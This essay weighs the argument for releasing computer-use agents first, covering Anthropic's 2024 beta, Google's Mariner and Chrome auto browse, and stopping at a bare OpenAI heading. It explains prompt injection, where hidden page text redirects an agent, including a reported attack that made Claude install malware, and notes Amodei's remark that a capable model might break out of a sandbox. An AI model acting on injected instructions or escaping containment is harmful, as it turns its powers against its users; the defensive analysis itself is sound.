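# The "others will release it anyway" argument for launching computer-use agents first

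## Computer-use agents and the case for releasing them first

A computer-use agent is an AI system that takes a request typed in ordinary language and carries it out by operating a computer as a person would, reading the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, opened a public beta of such an agent on 22 October 2024. It was the first frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to offer one to the public. Google and OpenAI showed theirs within about three months.

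An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can send messages, spend money and delete files, so a developer who worries about the risks has a reason to wait. A common reply is that waiting achieves nothing, because rivals will release the same thing anyway and the public is better off if a careful company releases it first. Whether a cautious developer should release first depends on how these agents work and fail, and on what exactly people mean by this reply.

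### How a computer-use agent works

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares designs using the task of adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar for 4 p.m. on 8 March. For a computer-use agent to do this, a program on the user's side takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns an action, such as a left click at the pixel coordinates of the button for a new event. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. The model might then return keystrokes for the meeting's title, followed in the next round by a click on the date. The program stops when the model returns ordinary text and no further action. Anthropic's current technical documentation, *Computer use tool*, calls this cycle the "agent loop", and OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides it into perception, reasoning and action.

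OpenAI's *Computer use* guide explains that the model interprets screenshots and plans the next step, while the developer's own software operates the keyboard and mouse. Simon Willison, a software developer who tried Anthropic's version on the day it came out, reports in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) that customers had to supply the computer. Anthropic gave them a demonstration that ran a Linux desktop inside a container, a sealed-off environment on their own machine. Because every click passes through the developer's software, that software can pause for a person's approval first. This check is easier to get wrong in newer versions, where a model may return several actions in one reply. Anthropic tells developers to put the human check before each action, because a single batch can complete a whole multistep operation.

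Inaccurate clicking held these systems back for some time. Willison notes that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could describe a screenshot but could not reliably give the coordinates of a point in it, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* states that training the model to count pixels was critical. Because the loop gives the model only a series of still pictures, the model also misses any notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

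A chatbot may run on the same model as a computer-use agent, but the agent acts on its output. If a chatbot gets the date of a meeting wrong, the person reading its answer may notice, whereas an agent will already have put the meeting in everyone's diary on the wrong date.

The other comparison is with software that works through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program offers to others. The calendar task takes one call through Google's API, with the title, date and time filled in. It takes many steps through the screen, and errors accumulate. An agent that performs each of twenty steps correctly 98 per cent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes the task about two times in three. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an API agent can do only what developers have chosen to expose, whereas a screen-driven agent can in principle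 operate any program with a visible interface, including old or closed software that has no API. A person can also watch a screen-driven agent work, click by click.

Part of that comparison is out of date. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, report that the strongest agents now do about as well through the screen as through APIs. Two years earlier, agents struggled to click precisely and relied on separate tools to find their targets. In the pair's own trial on four navigation and image segmentation tasks, the same model's scores through the two interfaces were within four points of each other. More precise clicking does not make screen-driven agents more secure, however. The owner of an API can require authentication for each command, restrict who may use it and limit how often. Screens designed for people put harmless buttons next to destructive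 ones, so Zhang and colleagues expect screen-driven agents to need extra safeguards.

Many of the products discussed here are browser agents, which work only in a web browser. Some of them read a page's code as well as its image, which helps them find the right button and also gives them more text to process.

### Prompt injection

The characteristic weakness of these agents is prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in a web page, email or file makes an agent act against its user's wishes. Suppose that, while booking the meeting, the agent opens a stranger's invitation with text in the notes field written for the agent rather than its user. The agent may treat the text as part of its task, whereas a person would find it odd and ignore it.

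The cause is the way language models take in text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, gives the standard account, in which the user's instructions and outside material become one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and pass through the same layers of the network. Conventional secure software keeps code and data apart by design, but a language model receives instructions and data as natural language in the same stream. Developers can mark outside text with delimiters or add a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts these as useful practices that still "do not create a hard security boundary".

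An injected instruction can fail, because a model may process it and still carry on with the user's task. Developers therefore test their agents with batches of attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. This rate does not measure how often an agent meets injected instructions in ordinary use. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Site owners as well as criminals can plant such text, so this is not a count of attacks. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. An agent that works only from screenshots would never encounter these, but one that reads the page's code might. The low overall rate is only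 moderately reassuring, since an attacker would choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

Computer-use agents are vulnerable here because they take anything that appears on the screen as input and can act on anything there that responds to a click. Anthropic advises developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, keep login details away from it, limit it to approved sites and have a person confirm consequential steps. But each precaution takes away some of what made the product attractive. For example, an agent without a login cannot put anything in the user's calendar.

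The problem has also persisted. On launch day in 2024, Willison quoted Anthropic's warning that its model, Claude, would sometimes follow commands found in content even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. The documentation for Anthropic's 2026 models contains nearly the same sentence. Since the launch, Anthropic has trained its models to resist injections and added classifiers that scan each screenshot for suspicious text, but it says the precautions remain important.

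### Three claims in one argument

The case for going first rests on three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The *replaceability claim* is that rivals will ship a similar agent at about the same time whatever the cautious developer does. It holds only if at least one capable rival is already well advanced with its own agent, that agent would give comparable powers to comparable numbers of people, and its release date does not depend on the first launch. The last condition is easy to overlook, and it fails if a rival releases its agent sooner because a competitor has just shown one. Even if the claim is true, it implies only that a launch adds little harm, not that it does any good, and it gives a developer no reason to prefer going first to going second or staying out.

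The *early-learning claim*, that it is safer to meet an agent's problems while the underlying model is still weak, might provide such a reason. Anthropic gave this reason in October 2024, when it judged it likely better to start "while models still only need AI Safety Level 2 safeguards", a grade on its own scale of protective measures. Three months later, OpenAI similarly presented its agent as part of an "iterative deployment strategy" in which feedback from real users would improve the safeguards. The claim holds, even for a company with no competitors, if public use reveals problems that internal testing misses, the lessons from a weak model carry over to a strong one, and the developer acts on them before the strong one arrives. But it does not obviously require a public launch, or being first. A research preview, meaning a release labelled experimental and usually limited to a small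 group, might teach much the same, and a developer can learn a good deal from watching another company's product fail.

The last claim is the *example-setting claim*, that a cautious developer's conduct leads rivals to adopt better safeguards. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It requires that rivals can see the safeguards well enough to copy them, and that they copy measures that their own testing, lawyers or customers' complaints would not have led them to adopt. Rivals must also copy the safeguards along with the product, since a launch draws attention to both. A developer could also set an example by holding back, so a defender of launching has to explain why the influence depends on having an agent on the market.

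People often combine these claims in a phrase like "better us than them", but two of them are in tension. Replaceability requires that rivals' plans do not respond to what the cautious developer does, while example-setting requires that they do. Both can be true only if the first launch changes how rivals release their agents but not when, which is a rather specific thing to believe about competitors who watch one another closely. The consequences also depend on which claim is false. If replaceability is false, the launch brought a risk forward, and whatever the developer learned or taught has to justify that. If replaceability is true and the other two claims are false, the launch did little damage and was an ordinary commercial decision.

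### Agents before October 2024

Other programs could operate a computer before Anthropic's beta, and researchers had been building test suites for web agents for years. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, lists MiniWoB++ (2017), which covers basic clicking, typing and form-filling; WebShop (2022), a simulated store; and Mind2Web and WebArena, both from 2023. University groups and company laboratories also published agents, including CogAgent in 2023 and WebVoyager in 2024.

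Start-ups tried to turn the idea into products. On 14 September 2022 Adept previewed a model that operated a web browser through an extension. It showed videos but did not release the model to the public, and in *ACT-1* (2022) it promised "careful, staged deployment". According to Krishnan's *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (2024), MultiOn had a first limited launch of its own browser extension in January 2023 and more than 30,000 people on a waiting list by that November. At the start of 2024 the open-source project Open Interpreter added a mode that controls the whole desktop. Its *The New Computer Update* lists commands for taking screenshots and for finding and clicking text or icons on the screen, and the project's manual describes the mode as "highly experimental". On 9 January 2024 Rabbit announced a pocket device, the r1, and claimed that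 a "Large Action Model" inside it could operate user interfaces, as reported in MacRumors' *Rabbit r1 AI Assistant Wants to Do Tasks for You* (2024). Dataconomy (2024) wrote that September that the device had disappointed many buyers. On 1 October, three weeks before Anthropic's launch, Rabbit gave all r1 users a web agent built on WebVoyager.

So "first" in this case means first from a frontier laboratory. The distinction matters somewhat because Open Interpreter had to combine a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4V with separate tools that located things on the screen, whereas Anthropic sold access to a leading model that was itself trained to click. It also matters for the claim that Anthropic set an example. Adept had promised staged release two years earlier, and MultiOn's co-founder Omar Shaya told Krishnan that his company was "taking a careful approach" because its AI took actions,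 so a rival that later released its agent in stages may not have learned to do so from Anthropic.

Other large companies were also developing computer-use agents. The Information reported in February 2024 that OpenAI was building software that would take over a customer's device and click, move the cursor and type to transfer data into a spreadsheet or fill in an expense report. Gomes and Sriram (2024) covered the report for Reuters in *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks*, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Android Authority's *OpenAI's next AI product could be after your job (again)* (2024) specified that there were two agents, one for the device and one for tasks on the web. Around the time of Anthropic's launch, the newsletter article *Claude Controls Computers* described several companies as racing to build such models. It mentioned Microsoft's OmniParser,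 a tool that identifies buttons and windows in screenshots, and Amazon's hiring of Adept's leaders in July 2024.

The February report is the best early support for the replaceability claim because it describes a frontier rival, OpenAI, working on the same product more than eight months before Anthropic showed its own. However, The Information relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the effort, and the launch date was unknown. OpenAI may have been a few weeks or a year from release in October 2024. Anthropic's restraint would have made almost no difference to when the public got such an agent only if OpenAI was weeks away.

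## Anthropic's computer-use beta, October 2024

Anthropic announced the first launch with the sentence "Claude can now use computers", but the release was an experimental feature for software developers that failed at most tasks and left much of the safety work to the customer. The company's stated reasons for the release were also narrower than the argument that rivals would have released such an agent anyway.

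### What Anthropic released

Developers could use the feature through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Google was therefore selling access to a competitor's computer-use agent before it had shown one of its own. The underlying model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was available to all of Anthropic's users, but people who used Claude as an ordinary chatbot could not let it control their mouse and keyboard.

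Customers had to supply the computer for the agent to use. Willison points out that OpenAI's Code Interpreter, by contrast, ran a model's code on a machine that OpenAI hosted. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* told developers to use a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one). The extra work kept some casual users away. But because customers supplied the computer, Anthropic saw only the screenshots and requests that passed through its API, and had little way to check whether a customer had isolated the agent or was running it on a laptop that held their email.

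Developers faced few formal barriers. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, records no identity checks on customers or similar restrictions. The price may have done more to discourage heavy use. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* reports that the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar paid $4 for a 15-minute business-research task. By launch day, six companies had begun to try the feature on tasks with dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. One of them, Replit, was using it to develop a way to check apps while its own software agent built them.

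Anthropic reported that Claude, working from screenshots alone, completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark that measures how well AI models use a computer. People generally manage 70 to 75 per cent, and the next-best system of the same kind scored 7.7 per cent (7.8 in the company's other launch post). With more steps per task, Claude reached 22.0 per cent. It had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. While staff were filming demonstrations, it accidentally stopped one recording and lost all the footage. In another, it broke off a coding task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

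These scores are weak evidence of how close rivals were. *Claude Controls Computers* names Cradle as the next-best system and puts OpenAI's GPT-4V at about 7.5 per cent, so Anthropic's score was roughly twice the best published result from any other system. But OpenAI had reportedly been building a dedicated agent since at least February, and a lead over GPT-4V is little indication of how that unreleased agent would have scored.

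### The safeguards

Anthropic took some precautions before the release. It used a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, to train the model in computer use, and kept the model off the internet during that training. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. According to the AI Agent Index, the external tests covered biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards, but the testers took no position on whether the model was fit to release.

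For the launch, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to detect when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. The beta opened two weeks before a US presidential election, so the company monitored requests related to elections. It also steered Claude away from writing and posting social media content, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. *Claude Controls Computers* adds that Anthropic restricted the creation of online accounts and said it might later lift the restrictions.

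Most of these measures deal with customers who want to do harm. For prompt injection, where the customer is the victim, Anthropic mainly offered advice. It told developers to begin with low-risk tasks, and Fast Company's *Anthropic gives its AI models limited ability to control your computer* reports that it already advised limiting the agent's access and having a person confirm consequential decisions. Digital Trends quotes a spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch that "humans remain in control by providing specific prompts". This gives little reassurance about prompt injection, in which someone other than the customer writes the injected prompt.

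Anthropic published little about how well the safeguards worked. Neither launch post gives error rates for the classifiers or an attack success rate for prompt injection, and the AI Agent Index lists the system's guardrails as "Unknown", although the posts describe some. This matters for the claim about setting an example, because a rival could learn from the launch that Anthropic used classifiers, but not how to build them or how well they worked. The advice to isolate the agent was easier to copy, because Anthropic published it with demonstration code.

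### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic officially justified releasing the agent on the grounds that the model's abilities were still limited. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in a version that took effect a week before the launch, lists two abilities that would require stronger safeguards than ASL-2. One is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher or dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic assessed the upgraded model, including its computer use, and concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were still enough. It reasoned that operating a computer gives a model more ways to apply its existing skills without greatly increasing them, so the company was mainly concerned about present-day harms such as spam and fraud.

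Later models might be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic preferred to introduce computer use before then. This early-learning claim is about whether Anthropic itself should introduce the feature sooner or later. Anthropic did not discuss rivals' plans in its launch posts. It mentioned other AI developers only to compare benchmark results and to claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first frontier model to offer computer use in a public beta.

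The ASL-2 rules for releasing a model require a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. None of these is specifically about prompt injection, because Anthropic wrote the policy for catastrophic risks and dealt with other harms elsewhere. A model that is far from being able to help someone build a weapon may still send its user's files to a stranger. The ASL-2 finding was a reason to think that failures would be limited in scale, but not that the agent was ready for its users.

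Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the early-learning claim the following month in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He thought it was "probably better to learn and explore this capability before the model is super capable", and expected petty scams to be the first misuse. He said Anthropic released the feature to developers first, through an API, partly because the model made mistakes and misclicked, so consumers could not leave it running on their computers for minutes at a time without boundaries and guardrails.

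Other remarks in the interview make the early-learning claim harder to rely on. Amodei said he would not be surprised if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and he guessed that models would be using computers very reliably within about a year. If so, Anthropic had only months to learn from a weak agent. When Fridman asked about sandboxing, or confining a model to a closed-off environment, Amodei replied that it would make no sense at ASL-4, since the model might be smart enough to break out of any box. Developers would instead have to look inside the model and verify its properties. Isolation was a central part of Anthropic's advice to customers in October 2024, and experience with it might help with the next few models, but on Amodei's account it would stop being useful once models became most dangerous.

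Anthropic also did not explain why the learning required a public beta. TechTarget's *Anthropic adds computer use AI tool to Claude* notes that Asana, Canva and DoorDash had used the tool before it became public, so Anthropic already had customers who could report problems. Wider access brings in more kinds of users, including independent security researchers, and would probably expose more faults. This is a reasonable defence of going public, but in its launch posts Anthropic said only that it wanted feedback from developers.

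Amodei discussed the "race to the top" separately in the same interview. His first example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without commercial use and published the results. Other companies then set up interpretability teams. He said some were inspired by the work and some were worried about looking less responsible. His other main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which prompted people at other companies to push for something similar. Both are safety practices, and Amodei did not cite the computer-use launch as an example.

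Amodei thought that influence depends on commercial success. When a company follows good practices and keeps its position in the market, customers, the public and potential employees notice, and other companies copy it. If he was right, Anthropic would have had less influence over how other companies built computer-use agents if it had not had one itself, which partly explains why a cautious developer could not set the same example by holding back. But Amodei did not expect example to be enough. He said that companies could not be trusted to keep to voluntary safety plans, and that for some dangers it hardly matters if three companies out of five are careful, so he wanted regulation by the end of 2025.

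### The replaceability claim in Anthropic's writing

Anthropic has made a broader version of the replaceability claim elsewhere. The earliest relevant text, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), argues that rapid progress will probably continue because more computing power, more data and better algorithms improve models in predictable ways. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It also argued that safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, a laboratory that is too cautious will end up studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also recognised that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described its strategy as a balancing act.

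This reasoning depends on the frontier moving forward whether or not Anthropic takes part. It is not a prediction that a rival will release any particular product, and it supports training large models more directly than selling them. The essay even describes Anthropic delaying a release. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed.

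In 2022 Anthropic treated a lead over the public state of the art as a reason to delay release. In October 2024 it had a lead again, with about twice the next-best published score on OSWorld, but this time it released first. The low risk of an ASL-2 model does not explain the change very well, since the Claude of 2022 was weaker still. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's allegation that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Private impressions are hard to verify, but the 2022 decision is at least consistent with the allegation.

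A footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the most explicit replaceability reasoning from the time of the launch. It covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote did not apply to computer use, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the thresholds. It also concerns relaxing safeguards in response to a reckless rival, whereas the argument for launching first is that a careful company can do better than its rivals by keeping its safeguards and moving sooner.

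Kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes a passage saying that powerful AI is "coming regardless". The passage refers to "our core views", so it appears to be Anthropic's own and to date from after March 2023. It describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less about safety. Amodei expressed a similar assumption in the interview when he explained why he had left OpenAI. He said that civilisation was "going down this path to very powerful AI" and that the question was how to do it. By 2025 Anthropic was applying the idea to a product, and described AI that uses a browser as inevitable.

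None of the earlier statements is about the October 2024 launch. Anthropic did not argue in its launch posts that rivals would have released the same thing anyway, nor did Amodei when he discussed computer use, and no other employee is known to have done so. Commentators who apply the argument to this launch are therefore partly reconstructing it from Anthropic's general outlook and press reports at the time about its competitors. A launch report reposted by Human Progress, for instance, mentions that companies such as OpenAI were working on equivalent tools and calls the situation "something of an arms race".

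The reconstruction is plausible, because people who believe powerful AI is coming regardless will probably think the same about one of its features. But we can't infer from that general belief how soon OpenAI would have released its agent.

### First reactions

Axios found it unexpected that Anthropic had "stole[n] a march" on OpenAI, because Anthropic presented itself as the more safety-conscious company and OpenAI had a record of releasing things faster. Axios suggested that the two companies were coming to agree that the best way to make AI safe was to release it quickly to developers and the public. It also warned that they would find it harder to focus on safety as development became a race. If Axios was right about the agreement, OpenAI would probably have released its agent early even without Anthropic's example. Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer*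 was less charitable, and described Anthropic as defending its decision to release a tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it.

Industry analysts disagreed about how new the risks were. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group told TechTarget, "I don't think it's smart to release yet", because he doubted that companies were ready to manage the security and safety problems. He expected sensible organisations to wait for guardrails while plenty of others went ahead. OpenAI staff also criticised the launch. Rowan Curran of Forrester pointed out that businesses already had robotic process automation, software that moves the pointer and types into other programs. This is a kind of replaceability argument, but the comparison is limited because conventional automation follows steps set out beforehand, so a sentence on a web page would not normally give it a new task.

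Some writers who worry about AI catastrophe approved of the decision, though they found the idea of an AI controlling a computer frightening. They thought a sufficiently advanced model would eventually be able to use a computer, and that it was reasonable to find out what goes wrong while the worst outcomes were still fairly mild. A working product might also persuade people who refuse to believe in an ability until they see it. Their main reservation was that the launch would draw more money and attention to such agents and so intensify the competition. The early-learning claim leaves out this drawback, which a smaller research preview might have reduced.

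Early users were enthusiastic but not always careful. Within two days, VentureBeat found people of varying technical ability using the agent, so the API did little to stop anyone determined to try it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described in *When you give a Claude a mouse* how he asked it to prepare lesson plans, left his computer and came back later to look at the drafts. He was pleased with the result and noticed no obvious errors. Much of the product's appeal was that users could walk away while it worked, although Amodei soon explained that they had been told not to leave it unattended without limits.

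On 25 October, days after the release, Willison (2024) reported in *ZombAIs* that Johann Rehberger had used a web page to make the agent install malware, which put the machine it was operating under an attacker's control. Willison thought this should surprise nobody who had been paying attention, and Anthropic itself had warned of such attacks. The episode gives the early-learning claim some support, since public access led an outsider to test the agent so quickly. But Rehberger confirmed a weakness that Anthropic already knew about, so whether the early release made later agents safer depends mostly on what the company then did to fix it.

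## Google's Project Mariner, December 2024

The evidence on how close Google was to release is more specific than the February report on OpenAI, which gave no launch date. On 26 October 2024, four days after the first launch, The Information reported that Google was developing an agent, code-named Project Jarvis, that would take over a person's web browser to gather research, buy a product or book a flight. Google planned to preview it as early as December, alongside its next flagship Gemini model. It did so on 11 December, under the name Project Mariner.

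### What Google had under way

The Information cited three people with direct knowledge of the product, two of whom gave the December date. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Preview AI That Takes Over PCs, Information Says* (2024), the plans were tentative, and a Google spokesperson declined to comment on "speculation".

Google then accidentally confirmed the project on 6 November, when an internal version of Jarvis appeared in the Chrome extension store and people could briefly download it, according to Android Authority's *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you* (2024). According to Engadget's *Google accidentally leaked a preview of its Jarvis AI*, a reporter who tried the extension could not get it to work because it required permissions that outsiders lacked, and Google removed the page by midafternoon. When Mariner appeared in December, a person familiar with the matter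 confirmed that it was the same project, according to Kowatek's *Jarvis, Google’s web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*.

This supports the replaceability claim better than the report on OpenAI does, because it comes from more people and includes a date that Google later met. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic's launch caused Google to build an agent or rush one out. Google could hardly have designed the product in four days, and within fifteen it had an extension that people could install. Google also tied the preview to a new model, and training one takes much longer than the seven weeks between the two announcements.

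The timing is less certain, however, because The Information's report came out after Anthropic's launch. Google may have chosen the December date, or brought it forward, between 22 and 26 October. A company can decide to show an existing prototype much faster than it can build one, and no schedule from before Anthropic's launch is public. The people who spoke to The Information compared Jarvis to Anthropic's product, so they already knew about the launch when they described Google's plans. They may have spoken because of it, since employees whose rival has just launched first have some reason to publicize their own project. A dated plan from September 2024 would settle the question. Without one, the evidence makes it very likely that Google would have had an agent even if Anthropic had not launched, and fairly likely that Google would have shown it at about the same time.

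### Mariner as announced

Google DeepMind's chief executive announced Mariner in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), describing it as an early research prototype. It was a browser agent that ran as an experimental Chrome extension, and Google gave it only to "trusted testers". Anthropic's agent worked from screenshots, but Mariner also read the text, code, images and forms that make up a page, so instructions hidden in the code could reach it.

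Mariner completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. This score isn't comparable with Anthropic's much lower score on OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole computer and not just a browser. Hassabis admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, and Kowatek mentions a task that took it nearly 12 minutes.

Google built two limits into Mariner. The agent could type, scroll or click only in the browser's active tab, where the user could see what it was doing, and it had to ask the user for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Anthropic had recommended that developers add this kind of confirmation but left them to build it. An injected instruction could still do damage in the active tab if the action it triggered didn't require confirmation.

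Hassabis said Google was trying to counter prompt injection by making the model prioritize the user's instructions over those it found in emails, documents or websites. Google was also using Gemini 2.0 to generate tests and training data automatically as part of its red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Hassabis gave no attack success rate for Mariner, so rivals and users could not tell how well these measures worked.

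The limited release also bears on the early-learning claim, because Google thought it could learn from an immature agent without offering it to everyone. Hassabis wanted to see how testers used the prototypes and "what lessons we can learn" before making them more widely available, which is close to Anthropic's reason for opening a public beta. But limiting access also meant less independent scrutiny. Johann Rehberger, who attacked Anthropic's agent within days of its release, would have needed an invitation to try the same on Mariner.

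### Wider access and closure

Google updated Mariner on 20 May 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Mariner*, and opened it to subscribers in the United States. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, users had to be adults with a personal account on Google AI Ultra, a paid plan. They could give the agent up to ten tasks at once and teach it new tasks by recording their screen while explaining the steps.

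This version removed the active-tab limit. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* explains that the agent now worked in browsers on virtual machines, and the user watched through a live view. This kept the agent out of the browser the user was already signed in to, much as Anthropic had advised its own customers to do. But it also made the agent harder to supervise, because nobody can closely follow ten live views at once.

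Google still required confirmation before financial transactions and said that accepting terms of service required it too. It added a mode in which Mariner stopped and asked the user to take over when a site required a password or payment details, and it tried to make the agent refuse prohibited tasks. It also warned that any of these safeguards might fail and told users to supervise important tasks closely. But its marketing at the May event, according to 9to5Google, promised an "Agent Mode" in the Gemini app that would handle complex tasks "with minimal oversight from you".

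Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, according to a website notice described in Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026). It had moved staff off the team in March. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) links the closure to the cost and slowness of processing constant screenshots, and to the popularity of newer agents that edit files and write code. Neither outlet mentions a safety concern. Google kept using the technology in other products, including Gemini Agent and the AI Mode of Google Search, according to *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (Roth, 2026). The closure was therefore a change of product rather than a decision to hold back the technology.

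### Auto browse in Chrome

By then Google had put a browser agent, called auto browse, into Chrome itself. The feature launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Tabriz describes it in *The new era of browsing* as a preview for American subscribers to the paid AI Pro or AI Ultra plan.

The move removed the isolation of the 2025 version. Auto browse works in the user's own browser and can reach every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use Google's password manager to sign in to other sites, although the model never receives the passwords. An attacker who takes control of such an agent could reach far more than one who takes control of a fresh browser on a virtual machine.

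Google added several defences to compensate, which Parker (2025) explained in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* the month before the launch. He assumed that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it has to read web pages. Google therefore has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, check each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action and none of the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker cannot address it directly through a web page. It can veto the action and have the planning model try again.

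Another defence limits which sites the agent can use. If a user asks it to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a supermarket basket, the full design lets the agent only read the recipe site, but both read and click on the supermarket site. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's email, a separate check that has not read the comment should block it, because the email site has nothing to do with the task. This protection is more robust than training alone because it does not depend on the planning model detecting the attack. It is weaker against an instruction that stays within the task, such as one to buy a particular brand. Parker also disclosed that Google had first built a simpler version without a separate list of read-only sites.

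Chrome also scans each page for injected instructions while the agent works, and Google offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who breach the security boundaries. Google's engineers judge each change by the attack success rate in automated tests, but Parker did not publish that rate. His account still gives competitors much more to copy than the 2024 announcement did, because he described how the parts fit together and what each can access.

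The confirmations also became more detailed. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent may hand a task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms or create an account. The agent aims to ask before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. Google later added starting a task to this list. The same help page makes users responsible for whatever the agent does, including purchases they did not expect.

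Google has since extended auto browse. On 30 July 2026, it let Gemini Spark, an assistant that carries out everyday tasks, use the feature with a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. Spark would still hand payments back to the user, according to *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026). Auto browse reached Android phones in the United States on 18 August, according to *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026).

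### Computer use for developers

Anthropic's first launch was a tool for developers. Google did not offer the public an equivalent until 7 October 2025, more than eleven months later, when Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced a public preview through the Gemini API. Versions of the same model had already been running Mariner. As with Anthropic's tool, the developer's own software took the screenshots and carried out the clicks.

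Google did more of the safety work itself than Anthropic had in 2024. A separate service assessed every action before the developer's software carried it out, and could block it or require a person's approval. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists payments, messages, access to health or financial records and changes to files among the actions that need approval. The terms of use prohibited developers from bypassing a required approval. However, Google could not see whether a person had clicked "yes", because the developer's software reported the answer.

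Google did not assess the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for the most severe risks, because the tool could only operate browsers and mobile interfaces. This reason is not very convincing by itself, because a browser can reach email, bank accounts and cloud servers. Anthropic had assessed computer use a year earlier and concluded that it adds little to a model's skills, which would have been a better reason.

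The 2025 model could not control a desktop. Google added that ability on 24 June 2026, when *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced an agent for browsers, phones and desktops. Google had trained the agent against simulated attacks, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that the company published no research or test results to support its claims about that training.

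Some restrictions became optional around this time. Google's current API documentation lists seven categories of action that can trigger a block or a confirmation request, and developers can turn off the checks for some of them. In Google's example, a developer turns off the check on changes to data so that an agent can tidy a folder of old logs, although changes to files were among the actions that needed approval in 2025. *Gemini Docs* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) records that the day after the June launch, Google added a warning that the system might still require confirmation after a developer had turned a policy off, and that the developer's software had to handle those requests. Google also offers a scan of each screenshot for injected instructions, but it is off by default. An experienced company with a locked-down test machine may not need these checks, but the developers who most need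 the scan are probably the least likely to know they have to turn it on.

These dates weaken the claim that Google would have released a comparable agent anyway. In December 2024, Google gave a browser agent to a group of invited testers, while any developer could already use Anthropic's agent on a full desktop. Google might have moved faster in an empty market, or more slowly without competitors to chase. But if Anthropic had held back and Google had kept to the same timetable, developers would have waited until October 2025 for a browser agent from Google and until June 2026 for one that could control a desktop. Whether the public would have had a comparable agent much sooner therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

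## OpenAI's Operator, January 2025

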